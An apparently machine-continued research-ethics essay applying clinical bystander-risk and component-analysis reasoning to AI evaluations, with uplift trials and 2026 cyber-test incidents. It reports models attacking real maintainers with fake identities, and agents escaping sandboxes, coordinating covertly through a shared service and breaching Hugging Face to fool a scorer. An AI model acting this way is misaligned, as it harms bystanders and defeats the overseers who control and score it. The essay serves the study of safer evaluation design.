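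Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018), in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, addressed risks to bystanders after serving on a panel about a proposed Zika trial. Researchers would have deliberately infected volunteers, who could then have infected others, and Zika can severely damage a fetus. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, reports that the panel thought such a trial might be justifiable in principle if researchers adequately protected participants and bystanders, but that it was not justifiable at the time. Vaccine field trials were already being planned, and it was unclear that infecting volunteers would speed up vaccine development enough.

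The panel accepted that a Zika vaccine would be valuable but asked how much this particular study would add, which is also the right question for AI developers. Detecting a dangerous model may be very valuable, but a test that only confirms what a developer already knows from a safer test has very little value. Shah and colleagues also proposed extra scrutiny for studies like the Zika trial. According to UW Newsroom's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, a small group of experts drawn from a national database would judge the study's merit, recommend precautions and publish its opinion.

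### How much risk without consent?

The main reason to set a stricter risk limit for bystanders is that they haven't heard of the study, let alone taken on some responsibility for the risk as participants do when they accept a dangerous procedure. Bystanders are also less protected in practice, since nobody screens out those who would be hurt most or monitors the rest for early signs of harm.

There are also arguments for allowing research to expose bystanders to some risk without their consent. People impose risks on strangers all the time, by driving for example, and a rule that required everyone's consent would stop nearly all such activity. Bystanders belong to the public that is supposed to benefit from the research. Unlike children in a drug trial, they may also be able to defend themselves, as a bank can with its security team.

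The comparison with driving is weaker than it looks, though. Drivers obey rules the public has had some say in, they usually carry insurance, and most of the people they endanger impose a similar risk on them. Hardly any of this is true of a company testing a model's ability to hack.

A limit on the risk to each person can also miss most of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test gives each of two million people a one-in-ten-million chance of death. That is about a twentieth of the risk of death in the riskier car trip that Rid and colleagues used as a comparator, so by SACHRP's threshold a board wouldn't need to consider the risk. But the expected number of deaths is 0.2. If a single volunteer bore the same expected harm, they would face a 20% chance of death, and no board would approve that without an extraordinary reason.

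If a test exposes *n* bystanders, each with a probability *p* of suffering a harm of size *h*, the expected harm to each person is *ph* and the total is *nph*. A cap on individual risk limits only *ph*. The fourth step of the net-risks test adds up net risks across procedures, but for AI experiments a reviewer would also have to add them up across people. Even the total doesn't distinguish scattered accidents from a single disaster, such as a pandemic, with the same expected number of deaths.

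How strict the limit on third-party risk should be depends partly on how burdensome it is to meet. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes two ways to deal with this risk when volunteers are deliberately infected. Researchers can seek consent from the people or communities at risk, or they can reduce the risk to nearly zero through biosafety procedures and strict isolation. Isolation works, but confining volunteers for as long as they are contagious places a significant burden on them.

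Isolating an AI model doesn't confine anyone, at least if the model has no interests. It does require more engineering from the researchers and may make their results less realistic. Bystanders to AI experiments therefore have a stronger claim to strict protection than bystanders to medical experiments. A defensible rule would keep the risk to each bystander minimal and also require the knowledge gained to justify the total risk. Researchers could exceed the individual limit only with permission from the people exposed, or from someone entitled to speak for them. This rule is extrapolated from the medical debate, and reviewers would still have to decide how much knowledge would justify a total risk of, for example, 0.2 expected deaths.

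### The Menlo Report and the Linux patches

Computer security researchers faced this problem before AI developers did. Someone studying a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, may be able to send commands to thousands of machines whose owners don't know about the infection. A mistake could damage many machines at once, and the researcher has no feasible way to ask every owner for consent.

The Menlo Report of 2012, whose lead authors were David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally, bases ethical review on whom a study might harm. Under the Common Rule, by contrast, a reviewer starts by asking whether the study has human subjects, roughly meaning living people about whom the researchers gather information. In the Menlo Report, respect for persons therefore extends to people the research affects but does not target. Beneficence requires researchers to identify the possible harms to each group, reduce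 them, and plan how to limit any that still occur. Justice requires them to distribute the burdens fairly, which weighs against choosing people merely because their systems are easy to reach. The report adds a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, which covers legal checks, openness about methods and accountability.

The report is voluntary guidance and sets no limit on risk. Still, applying it to a study that began eight years later would have raised awkward questions. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether a contributor could sneak security flaws into Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet. Under false names, they emailed a few small patches to maintainers, the people who review proposed changes. The patches appeared to fix minor bugs but would have introduced vulnerabilities. By the researchers'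 account, they revealed the problem as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, so no flawed code from the experiment entered Linux.

Wu and Lu did not initially apply to their university's IRB because they did not think they were doing research on people. When the board later considered the study, it agreed that it was not human research. The researchers said they were studying the patching process, not individual behaviour, and had collected no personal information.

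Many maintainers were furious. In April 2021, after members of the same research group sent more faulty patches, a senior Linux developer barred the university from contributing. Volunteers then re-examined more than 400 of its earlier contributions, most of which were fine. Wu and Lu apologised for wasting the maintainers' time without their permission and withdrew their paper from a leading security conference.

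The IRB's ruling is questionable even under the Common Rule, since the researchers had dealt with particular people and observed how they responded. But *Journalists, district attorneys and researchers* discusses a similar case, a study of specialist medical practices that officially had no human subjects, although front-office staff could have lost their jobs if anyone had identified and fined the practices. Both studies examined institutions, and the risk fell on the people who worked there.

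Component analysis would have required Wu and Lu to justify the deception separately from the rest of their paper. Security consultants who test a company's defences normally get permission from someone in charge without warning the staff. Wu and Lu could have sought similar permission from senior Linux developers, who could also have made sure that no bad patch got through. The developers might have refused, or word might have leaked, but Wu and Lu didn't try this less intrusive option.

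### The UK test in July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, unintentionally exposed open-source maintainers to a similar kind of deception. While comparing two simulated networks, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. Staff switched off the developers' filters against hacking and gave the models access to the open internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* gives two reasons for the access: the models needed to download tools, and the institute wanted to match the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

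In ten runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

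Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but by then the behaviour had been going on for about three days. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. UK AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled what happened. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also made the task appear to have no solution within the intended limits. That mistake probably made harm to bystanders more likely and certainly made the results less informative.

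The institute now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Component analysis supports the same rule. If a model needs tools, staff can put them on a local server. Staff need the open internet only to reproduce a human attacker's conditions, and the value of doing so must justify the risk to strangers without counting the value of the rest of the test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's attempt to explain why the model attacked. The researchers simulated the situation just before the attack and added evidence, in the model's summary of its earlier work, that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, although when asked directly it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When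 the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues thought the evidence supported a diagnosis of "motivated reasoning", in which the model uses bad arguments to conclude that its approach is acceptable. Most of the other models they tested also attacked in situations where they acknowledged the harm when asked separately.

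Anthropic reached a similarly severe verdict in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It found that unsanctioned actions had affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, described the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty.

A reviewer therefore can't count a model's good judgement among the protections for bystanders. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reaches the same view and calls for test environments that prevent harm however the model behaves. The simulated replays were tests of this kind, and they produced a good deal of knowledge without exposing any bystanders. However, Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour.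 If later models are even better at recognising simulations, strict isolation will make results less valid, and evaluators will have a stronger reason to ask for access to the real internet.

The Minnesota researchers deliberately deceived maintainers but had a plan to stop before any damage was done. The UK institute did not intend to deceive anyone, so it had no plan for stopping a deception. The Minnesota study looks ethically worse, but the UK test was probably more dangerous. An IRB that followed the Minnesota ruling would have had even less reason to review the UK test, because the institute was not studying people at all. Whether someone is a human subject depends on what researchers want to learn, which is a poor guide to who might get hurt.

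### Could the model be a subject?

If an AI model can be harmed, its evaluation may have one participant after all, the model itself. The analysis would then have to consider direct benefit, consent and withdrawal again, with the model as the patient.

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, explain why possible harm to the AI systems themselves deserves some attention. Many philosophers hold that any being capable of experiences that feel good or bad matters morally for its own sake. Researchers disagree about whether software could be such a being. Computational functionalists think that the right computations are enough for consciousness, while others, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, think that it requires life. Butlin and Lappas saw little reason to believe that any system existing at the time was conscious. But they cited the philosopher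 David Chalmers, who put the chance of conscious successors to language models within a decade at 25% or more. Because developers can easily copy a model, an experiment that harmed one could harm many.

The practical objection is that nobody knows how to measure harm to a model. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared Claude models' stated preferences with their behaviour in a virtual building whose rooms held messages on their favourite topics, coding problems, dull tasks and criticism. The two often matched, though more closely in some models than in others. The models' answers to a wellbeing questionnaire changed when the researchers altered the prompts without changing their meaning. Tagliabue and Dung remained uncertain whether they had measured welfare at all, and they had assumed from the start that the models might be capable of it.

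A model's consent would be even harder to interpret, because its developer could train it to agree. A right to refuse would also be risky, because refusal would be most useful to a model that was concealing something. Butlin and Lappas warned that misplaced concern for AI systems could waste resources and even lead people to neglect human welfare.

At present these arguments support precautions that take little effort, such as replacing a distressing scenario with a neutral one if it would answer the same question, but not giving the model a veto or connecting a test to the open internet so that the model is less confined.

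## What would component analysis have changed in OpenAI's July 2026 cyber evaluation?

OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 did more damage than the UK institute's, and OpenAI has published enough about them for a reviewer to assess each component of the evaluation separately. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators used component analysis, so the verdicts here are new. They rest largely on OpenAI's own account of the tests.

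### What OpenAI was measuring

The evaluation used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks built from real security flaws that developers had already fixed. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it. The model had to turn these into a working attack on an isolated copy of the software and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. With two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120.

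According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI runs such evaluations to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need before deployment. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the incident, on July 21, it explained that it had left out the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking because it wanted to estimate the most the models could do.

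The test subjects were agents, copies of a model that can use tools and work through a long task on their own. They ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection. But OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal service for installing software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR with Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from July 7 onwards. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through the package service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also escaped containment and reached outside systems, and about 700 of the agents exchanging messages joined an attack on Hugging Face.

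OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions. In METR's slightly different account, the agents already knew how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to reject flags obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check.

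### Who was harmed

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

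Hugging Face did much of this without knowing who had attacked it. OpenAI did not know either for about a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI connected its own agents to the breach on July 20, four days after Hugging Face made the breach public.

The agents also used four accounts on four other services, including one as a relay and one to store data. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was among those affected. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Modal as saying that its platform was not compromised and that the customer had left an access point open to anyone on the internet. The customer was still a bystander, because leaving an access point open doesn't amount to agreeing to take part in a test.

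### Is there a substitute for therapeutic warrant?

A reviewer could divide the evaluation into at least five components:

1. OpenAI removed the safeguards that it uses in its products.
2. It did not monitor the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.
3. It gave the agents shared infrastructure with a route to the internet.
4. It allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products do.
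5. It included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved in its internal evaluations.

None of these components offered a participant any benefit, so none had therapeutic warrant in the clinical sense, and the knowledge each one produced would have to justify its risk. If something else could take the place of therapeutic warrant, though, some of them might not need to be justified by the knowledge they produced.

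The most tempting baseline is what OpenAI would have done anyway in ordinary development. This parallels Weijer's point that a trial of treatments in equipoise adds little risk for the patients who enrol. If OpenAI would have run the same model on the same infrastructure for ordinary training, using that infrastructure for the evaluation arguably added no risk.

A rule that exempts ordinary practice would have excused the package service, because OpenAI also used it in ordinary training. But the service was already a risk there. In May, agents in training runs unrelated to hacking were using it to leave messages and reach the internet. Under such a rule, a company that took more risks in its daily work would have to justify fewer of the risks in its evaluations.

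Therapeutic procedures get separate treatment because the patient stands to gain from them, and the parallel also leaves this out. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's ordinary training that could make up for an attack. It might gain from the evaluation, since better knowledge of what models can do should lead to better safeguards against criminals who use them. But that benefit comes through the knowledge and goes to everyone, so it is social value, and counting it as a direct benefit too would be double counting.

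So nothing can substitute for therapeutic warrant, and every component's risk has to be justified by what it adds to the result. Reviewers can still usefully sort components by whether there is evidence that they change what the evaluation can show. Reviewers should have components without such evidence removed or replaced, and for the rest they have to weigh the knowledge gained against the risk.

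### Risks that bought no knowledge

The lack of monitoring is the clearest example of what component analysis would have changed. OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought in many of its frontier training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. A monitor that only reads and raises alarms doesn't change the task or the agent's tools, so leaving it out made the results no more informative.

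OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July might not have done as well, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the investigation to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff let the run continue after a security tool flagged related activity on June 27. Still, running the evaluation without the monitor saved OpenAI only computing power, about a fifth of what the evaluation itself used if its later estimate applies. The study's scientific design didn't depend on that saving, so component analysis would have required the monitor.

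Component analysis would have assessed the packages separately from the service that delivered them. Without ordinary software tools, the agents would probably have done worse, and the result would have understated their ability. Wang and colleagues also let their agents install packages, through a filter that blocked all but an approved list of destinations. But the agents didn't need a live service that could contact the internet, or one that thousands of other agents were using at the same time. OpenAI could have given each run its own read-only copy of the packages.

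OpenAI says it used the service to reduce direct contact with outside systems and make its operations more reliable. Those are reasonable aims, and the first is a safety aim, but neither concerns measurement. If anything, sharing made the measurement worse, because a score is supposed to measure what one agent can do with a given budget, and it does that much less well if the agent had help from hundreds of others.

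OpenAI also weakened the result by checking only whether the agent had captured the flag. Wang and colleagues count a success only if the model also used the flaw it was given. In their tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but met that condition for only 120. Some of the other 90 attacks were impressive, since the model had found and exploited a different flaw. But a scorer that checks only the flag can't distinguish such an attack from an answer that the agent got by cheating. Leaving out the check on the flaw probably didn't make the evaluation more dangerous, because the agents assumed that the check was there, but it reduced the knowledge that OpenAI could weigh against every other risk.

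### Where safety and measurement conflict

Unlike running without a monitor, removing the classifiers passes the test. OpenAI could not have measured the model's capabilities with them on. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default classifiers back on for GPT-5.5, the classifiers blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the model had used a single tool. Removing them did add a real risk, since METR thinks it likely that they would also have blocked many of the agents' actions against Hugging Face. A reviewer could reasonably accept that risk for the knowledge gained if the isolation and monitoring were strong enough to make up for it.

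OpenAI's other product safeguards shouldn't all be judged the same way. One is auto-review, in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. An agent doesn't need to touch anything outside the test to attack its assigned target, so OpenAI could have used a version that allowed attacks on the target and blocked actions outside the test. OpenAI would still have learned all or nearly all of what it did from the evaluation.

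The production set-up is the harder case. It consists of the standing instructions OpenAI gives its models and the software that connects them to their tools. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that this tendency can be more than 100 times lower with the production set-up than with the lighter set-up it uses for research models.

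That is a large reduction in risk, but it may change what the evaluation measures. Instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harm could make a model give up on a legitimate task, and a thief who stole the model would not use them. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks its models solve under the production set-up, and without that figure nobody can say what the lighter set-up adds to the evaluation. A reviewer could have asked for a pilot that ran both set-ups on a sample of solvable tasks, in strict isolation, and compared the scores. If they were about the same, there would be no justification for using the lighter set-up. Forlini noted that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how much the wording mattered.

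A 100-fold reduction can also leave a substantial risk in an evaluation this large. If each of *n* agents independently has a probability *p* of breaking out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose there are 20,000 agents and *p* is one in 1,000, a figure invented for illustration. A breakout is then practically certain. If the production set-up cuts *p* to one in 100,000, the chance is still about 18%. These agents were not independent, because one that found a way out could share it with the others. The production set-up would have been a good second line of defence, but it would not have replaced isolation.

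Very high reasoning effort also had a benefit. Wang and colleagues let Claude Mythos Preview work for six hours on each task and found that it kept solving new ones well after the second hour, with no clear plateau, so a short test would have understated what a patient attacker could do with it. But OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the message board. The obvious compromise is to raise the budget in steps and inspect the agents' behaviour before each increase. This takes longer but preserves the full final measurement.

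The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks are probably impossible. Wang and colleagues had warned in May that some of the flaws might not be exploitable, and METR reports that the benchmark's developers estimate this is true of roughly 30–40% of the targets. An impossible task can't show how good a model is at hacking, though it may show what a model does when it gets stuck.

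Dropping all 198 unsolved tasks would have been too simple, however. Tasks that no earlier model has solved would best reveal a jump in ability, and nobody has a full set of solutions that would show which tasks are possible. A better design would put the unsolved tasks in a separate run with the strictest isolation. It would also let an agent report that a task is impossible and not count that report as a failure. OpenAI now says it is expanding training that rewards models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely.

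The choice of model also belongs on the list of components, although OpenAI doesn't discuss it in these terms. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI justifies these evaluations by the need to choose safeguards before deployment, but that reason doesn't apply to a model that won't be deployed. OpenAI might still have used the results to decide how tightly to secure the model or to predict what its successors could do. A reviewer should have asked what OpenAI would use the research model's score for, and whether a smaller run would have been enough.

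Many of these changes would make the evaluation less realistic. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that evaluators cannot perfectly reproduce real conditions in a safe test and, after the recent containment failures, should not try to. It recommends that they disclose the limits of their results instead. This is sensible where the loss of realism is modest, but it would be a poor answer to the classifier problem, since a test that the filters block before it starts produces no results.

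### The incidents at outside evaluators

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that its models had also reached real systems in tests run by two outside organisations. One was the UK institute, which had deliberately switched on internet access. The other was Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and other developers.

Irregular had set models a capture-the-flag exercise, a common form of hacking practice in which the player breaks into a simulated system to find hidden information. It told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environment connected, and the name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain. A model attacked the real website, apparently believing it was part of the simulation, and found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI said the model had needed only a basic flaw to get in. Irregular then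 paused the evaluations, and by early August it had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

Component analysis would have helped less here than with OpenAI's own evaluation. A reviewer judges the components in the plan, and Irregular's plan did not include internet access. The reviewer would have approved the isolation without learning that it didn't exist. So somebody has to check that the environment matches the description before the model starts. Even a simple test, such as trying to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox, might have caught this error.

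But the target's name was part of the plan, and a careful reviewer could have objected to it. Irregular could have used a domain name permanently reserved for testing without affecting the result. The model's judgement offered no protection, even if the model was perfectly well behaved, because it had been told that everything it could see was simulated.

### Could a reviewer have known?

The dangerous components of an evaluation are easy to pick out after it has gone wrong. So to be fair to OpenAI, a reviewer should use only what somebody at the company could have known on July 7, when it restarted its cyber evaluations.

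A good deal was already known before the evaluation. The warning about impossible tasks was two months old. Wang and colleagues had restricted their agents' network access partly to stop them from looking up answers, so cheating was also a known risk. They had also seen agents decide that a flaw was unexploitable and look for something else to attack. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and on July 4, heavy use by agents had knocked out the package service. OpenAI already had monitors, and it could have checked its own records for tasks that no model had ever solved.

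Other facts emerged only in the investigation, including the 93% figure, the 100-fold reduction and the readiness of hundreds of agents to work together. Without them, a reviewer in early July would have had no strong reason to insist on the production set-up. But the case for monitoring the agents and giving each run its own copy of the software didn't depend on these findings.

The reviewer might not have heard about the warnings. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, so a reviewer who relied on them wouldn't have known either. Component analysis can force somebody to ask why thousands of agents share a service, but that person won't get the answer from their own team if the people who know it are in another.

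Component analysis could have helped even though the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. No reviewer could have listed a weakness that OpenAI's tests and the software's own developer had missed, but it would have been enough to ask whether the agents needed any route to the internet. Removing an unnecessary connection also removes any unknown flaws in it. Unknown flaws remain a problem for barriers that an evaluation can't do without, such as the sandbox itself. They are a particular problem with ExploitGym because it measures how well a model breaks through software defences, so the models with the most alarming scores are also the ones that such defences are least likely to contain.

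### When components are dangerous only together

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", and METR also traces it to several components. Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, which drew them to the package service, where they found one another. Because OpenAI had launched so many agents at once and given some of them budgets that lasted for days, they could then take on projects that no single agent could have managed. This interaction between components is a serious objection to a method designed to judge them separately.

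Suppose a breach requires an impossible task, a large budget and a shared service. Using invented numbers, say the expected harm is 9 when all three are present and zero if any one is missing. A reviewer who considers each component on its own finds no risk in any of them and approves an evaluation with an expected harm of 9. Adding up the separate risks, as in the fourth step of the net-risks test, doesn't help because the total is still zero.

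The remedy is to judge each component in the company of the others. If R is the expected harm of the whole evaluation and R₋ᵢ is the expected harm without component *i*, then the risk to charge to that component is

Mᵢ = R − R₋ᵢ

In the example, each component now carries a risk of 9. The reviewer shouldn't add the three figures, because the total of 27 is three times the real harm. But the figures do show that removing any one component would prevent the breach, so the reviewer can choose the one whose removal would lose the least knowledge. In OpenAI's case that was plainly the shared service. The reviewer still judges each component's benefits separately, so the value of the large budget can't justify including the service.

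This calculation can miss a risk when an evaluation has more than one route to the internet. If either of two routes is enough for a breach, removing one leaves the expected harm unchanged, so Mᵢ is zero for both and each looks harmless. Something like this happened when OpenAI rebuilt the package service on July 6 and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. By July 8, agents had found another way out through the same service. A reviewer should therefore treat all routes to the internet as a single component and ask what the evaluation would lose without them.

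## Against what alternative should an experiment's net risk be measured?

To judge one component of an evaluation, a reviewer can compare the evaluation with a slightly safer version that omits it. Deciding whether to run the evaluation at all requires a different comparison, because the net-risks test counts only the risk that a procedure adds beyond that of the available alternatives. For a patient in a drug trial, the main alternative is usually the care they would get outside it. A developer has no such obvious baseline, since it could release the model untested, keep it off the market, run a milder test or leave the work to a competitor. The same experiment can look reckless or prudent depending on which of these options it is compared with.

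Biological uplift studies are a useful case because each has a built-in comparison. That comparison answers a scientific question, but people can easily mistake it for an answer to the ethical one.

### What uplift studies have found

Researchers running an uplift study usually assign people to groups by chance and give every group the same task. One group may use the internet, and another may use the internet and an AI model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend also testing the model alone, since a person who scores well might only be passing on its answer. They measure uplift as a ratio:

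U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

A value of 1 means the model made no difference. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a safe stand-in task that needs similar skills or knowledge.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is an early example. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat, some with only the internet and some with GPT-4 as well. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

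Later studies had people do the laboratory work themselves. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which staff with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular peptide. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, in which 153 novices worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The five tasks were pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus used in the trial is not known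 to cause disease and is used in gene therapy to carry genes into cells.

Only four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help with some steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated a typical uplift of about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But the lack of a difference on the main outcome is weak evidence of safety. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

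Models helped much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI models. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, so it overstates the rise in accuracy itself.)

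On one set of tasks, the models gave no advantage, and the internet group scored 0.58 against 0.53 for the model group. Both groups had received the published paper that described the method. Zhang and colleagues think this removed the advantage, although an omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also complicate the result. If they are right, what the control group gets to read can determine whether a model looks dangerous.

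Developers' own trials are smaller and often involve experts. In the system card it published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial that gave PhD biologists 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and ten using the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than six biologists with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete one.

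In a June 2026 trial on chemical weapons, Anthropic gave seven PhD chemists access to Claude Mythos 5 and three others only the internet. Researchers can learn very little from a control group of three. If people without a model succeed 6.6% of the time, as in the wet-lab trial, there is about an 81% chance that all three will fail. If they do, a single success among the seven makes U infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign of an entirely new capability.

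For the Mythos 5.1 system card in September, Anthropic paired five biologists with AI experts to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Anthropic described no control group working without the model, but seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it. Such opinions are a poor substitute for a control group. In the wet-lab trial, people without models became more convinced over time that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 findings, MCNAIR encouraged Anthropic to scale up its human-run evaluations.

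### The participants and everyone else

Unlike OpenAI's July evaluation, an uplift study has human participants, so an IRB can review it. The IRB company Advarra approved the wet-lab trial. The participants gave written consent, took safety training, received hourly pay and could leave without penalty. For them the comparison is simple, because the alternative was not to take part.

The more serious risk is to other people. The trial gave 153 novices, including the control group, up to eight weeks of practice at steps involved in building a virus. One of them could in principle misuse those skills later, or somebody could steal the records of which methods and prompts had worked. Using a safe stand-in task doesn't remove this problem. Vaccaro and colleagues want success at the stand-in task to predict success at the dangerous one, but the better it does so, the better the practice is likely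 to prepare people for the dangerous task.

An IRB might not consider the risk to outsiders, because the Common Rule tells boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's knowledge among the research risks they review. Hong and colleagues also consulted an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. The risk to outsiders from their trial was probably small, since most participants were undergraduates, the materials were safe and few people finished. The risk could be much larger in a study that asked experts to design something new with an unreleased model.

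### One trial and four alternatives

Suppose a developer wants to run a wet-lab trial of an unreleased model after removing its refusals. The trial has an expected harm to outsiders of 3, in invented units, from the practice it gives participants and the chance of a leak. Its results would help the developer choose safeguards, which would leave an expected harm of 4 after release, for a total of 7. The table compares this with four alternatives, whose numbers are also invented. The safer test in the table might ask participants for written protocols instead of laboratory work, and the other developer is more careless but shares its results.

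| Alternative | Harm from testing | Harm after release | Total | Net risk of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model untested | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 − 10 = −3 |
| Do not release it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 − 0 = +7 |
| Run a safer test, then release | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 − 6 = +1 |
| Let another developer run the trial | 5 | 4 | 9 | 7 − 9 = −2 |

A negative figure means that the trial leaves outsiders safer than the alternative would. (The formula given earlier would record it as zero.)

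A developer that wants to run the trial can't justify it by showing that it is less risky than releasing the model untested, though it will be tempted to. The developer controls whether that release happens, so it can avoid that risk without running the trial.

The net-risks test uses the best available alternative as its comparison. If harm were all that mattered, the best alternative would be not to release the model, but the table leaves out the benefits people would lose without it. If those benefits are worth 8 to the same outsiders, the safer test is the best alternative. Its balance is 2 and the full trial's is 1, so the trial's net risk is 1. If the benefits are worth only 4, not releasing the model is the best alternative and the trial's net risk is 3.

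Another option is to skip the trial and act as though it had gone badly. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5, which it treated as having High biological and chemical capability without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. If such precautions reduced the harm after release to 5 without testing, they would be better than the safer test, although they might block more requests from legitimate biologists. The trial would then be worth running only if its result could change what the developer did next. Anthropic applies similar reasoning when it says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier.

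A developer could also release the model first and test it afterwards. One of the wet-lab trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), argues that long trials don't fit companies' release schedules, since four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year. Testing after release may be tolerable if the risk in the meantime is low and the developer can tighten the model's safeguards later, but a developer cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them. The stakes may be high, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

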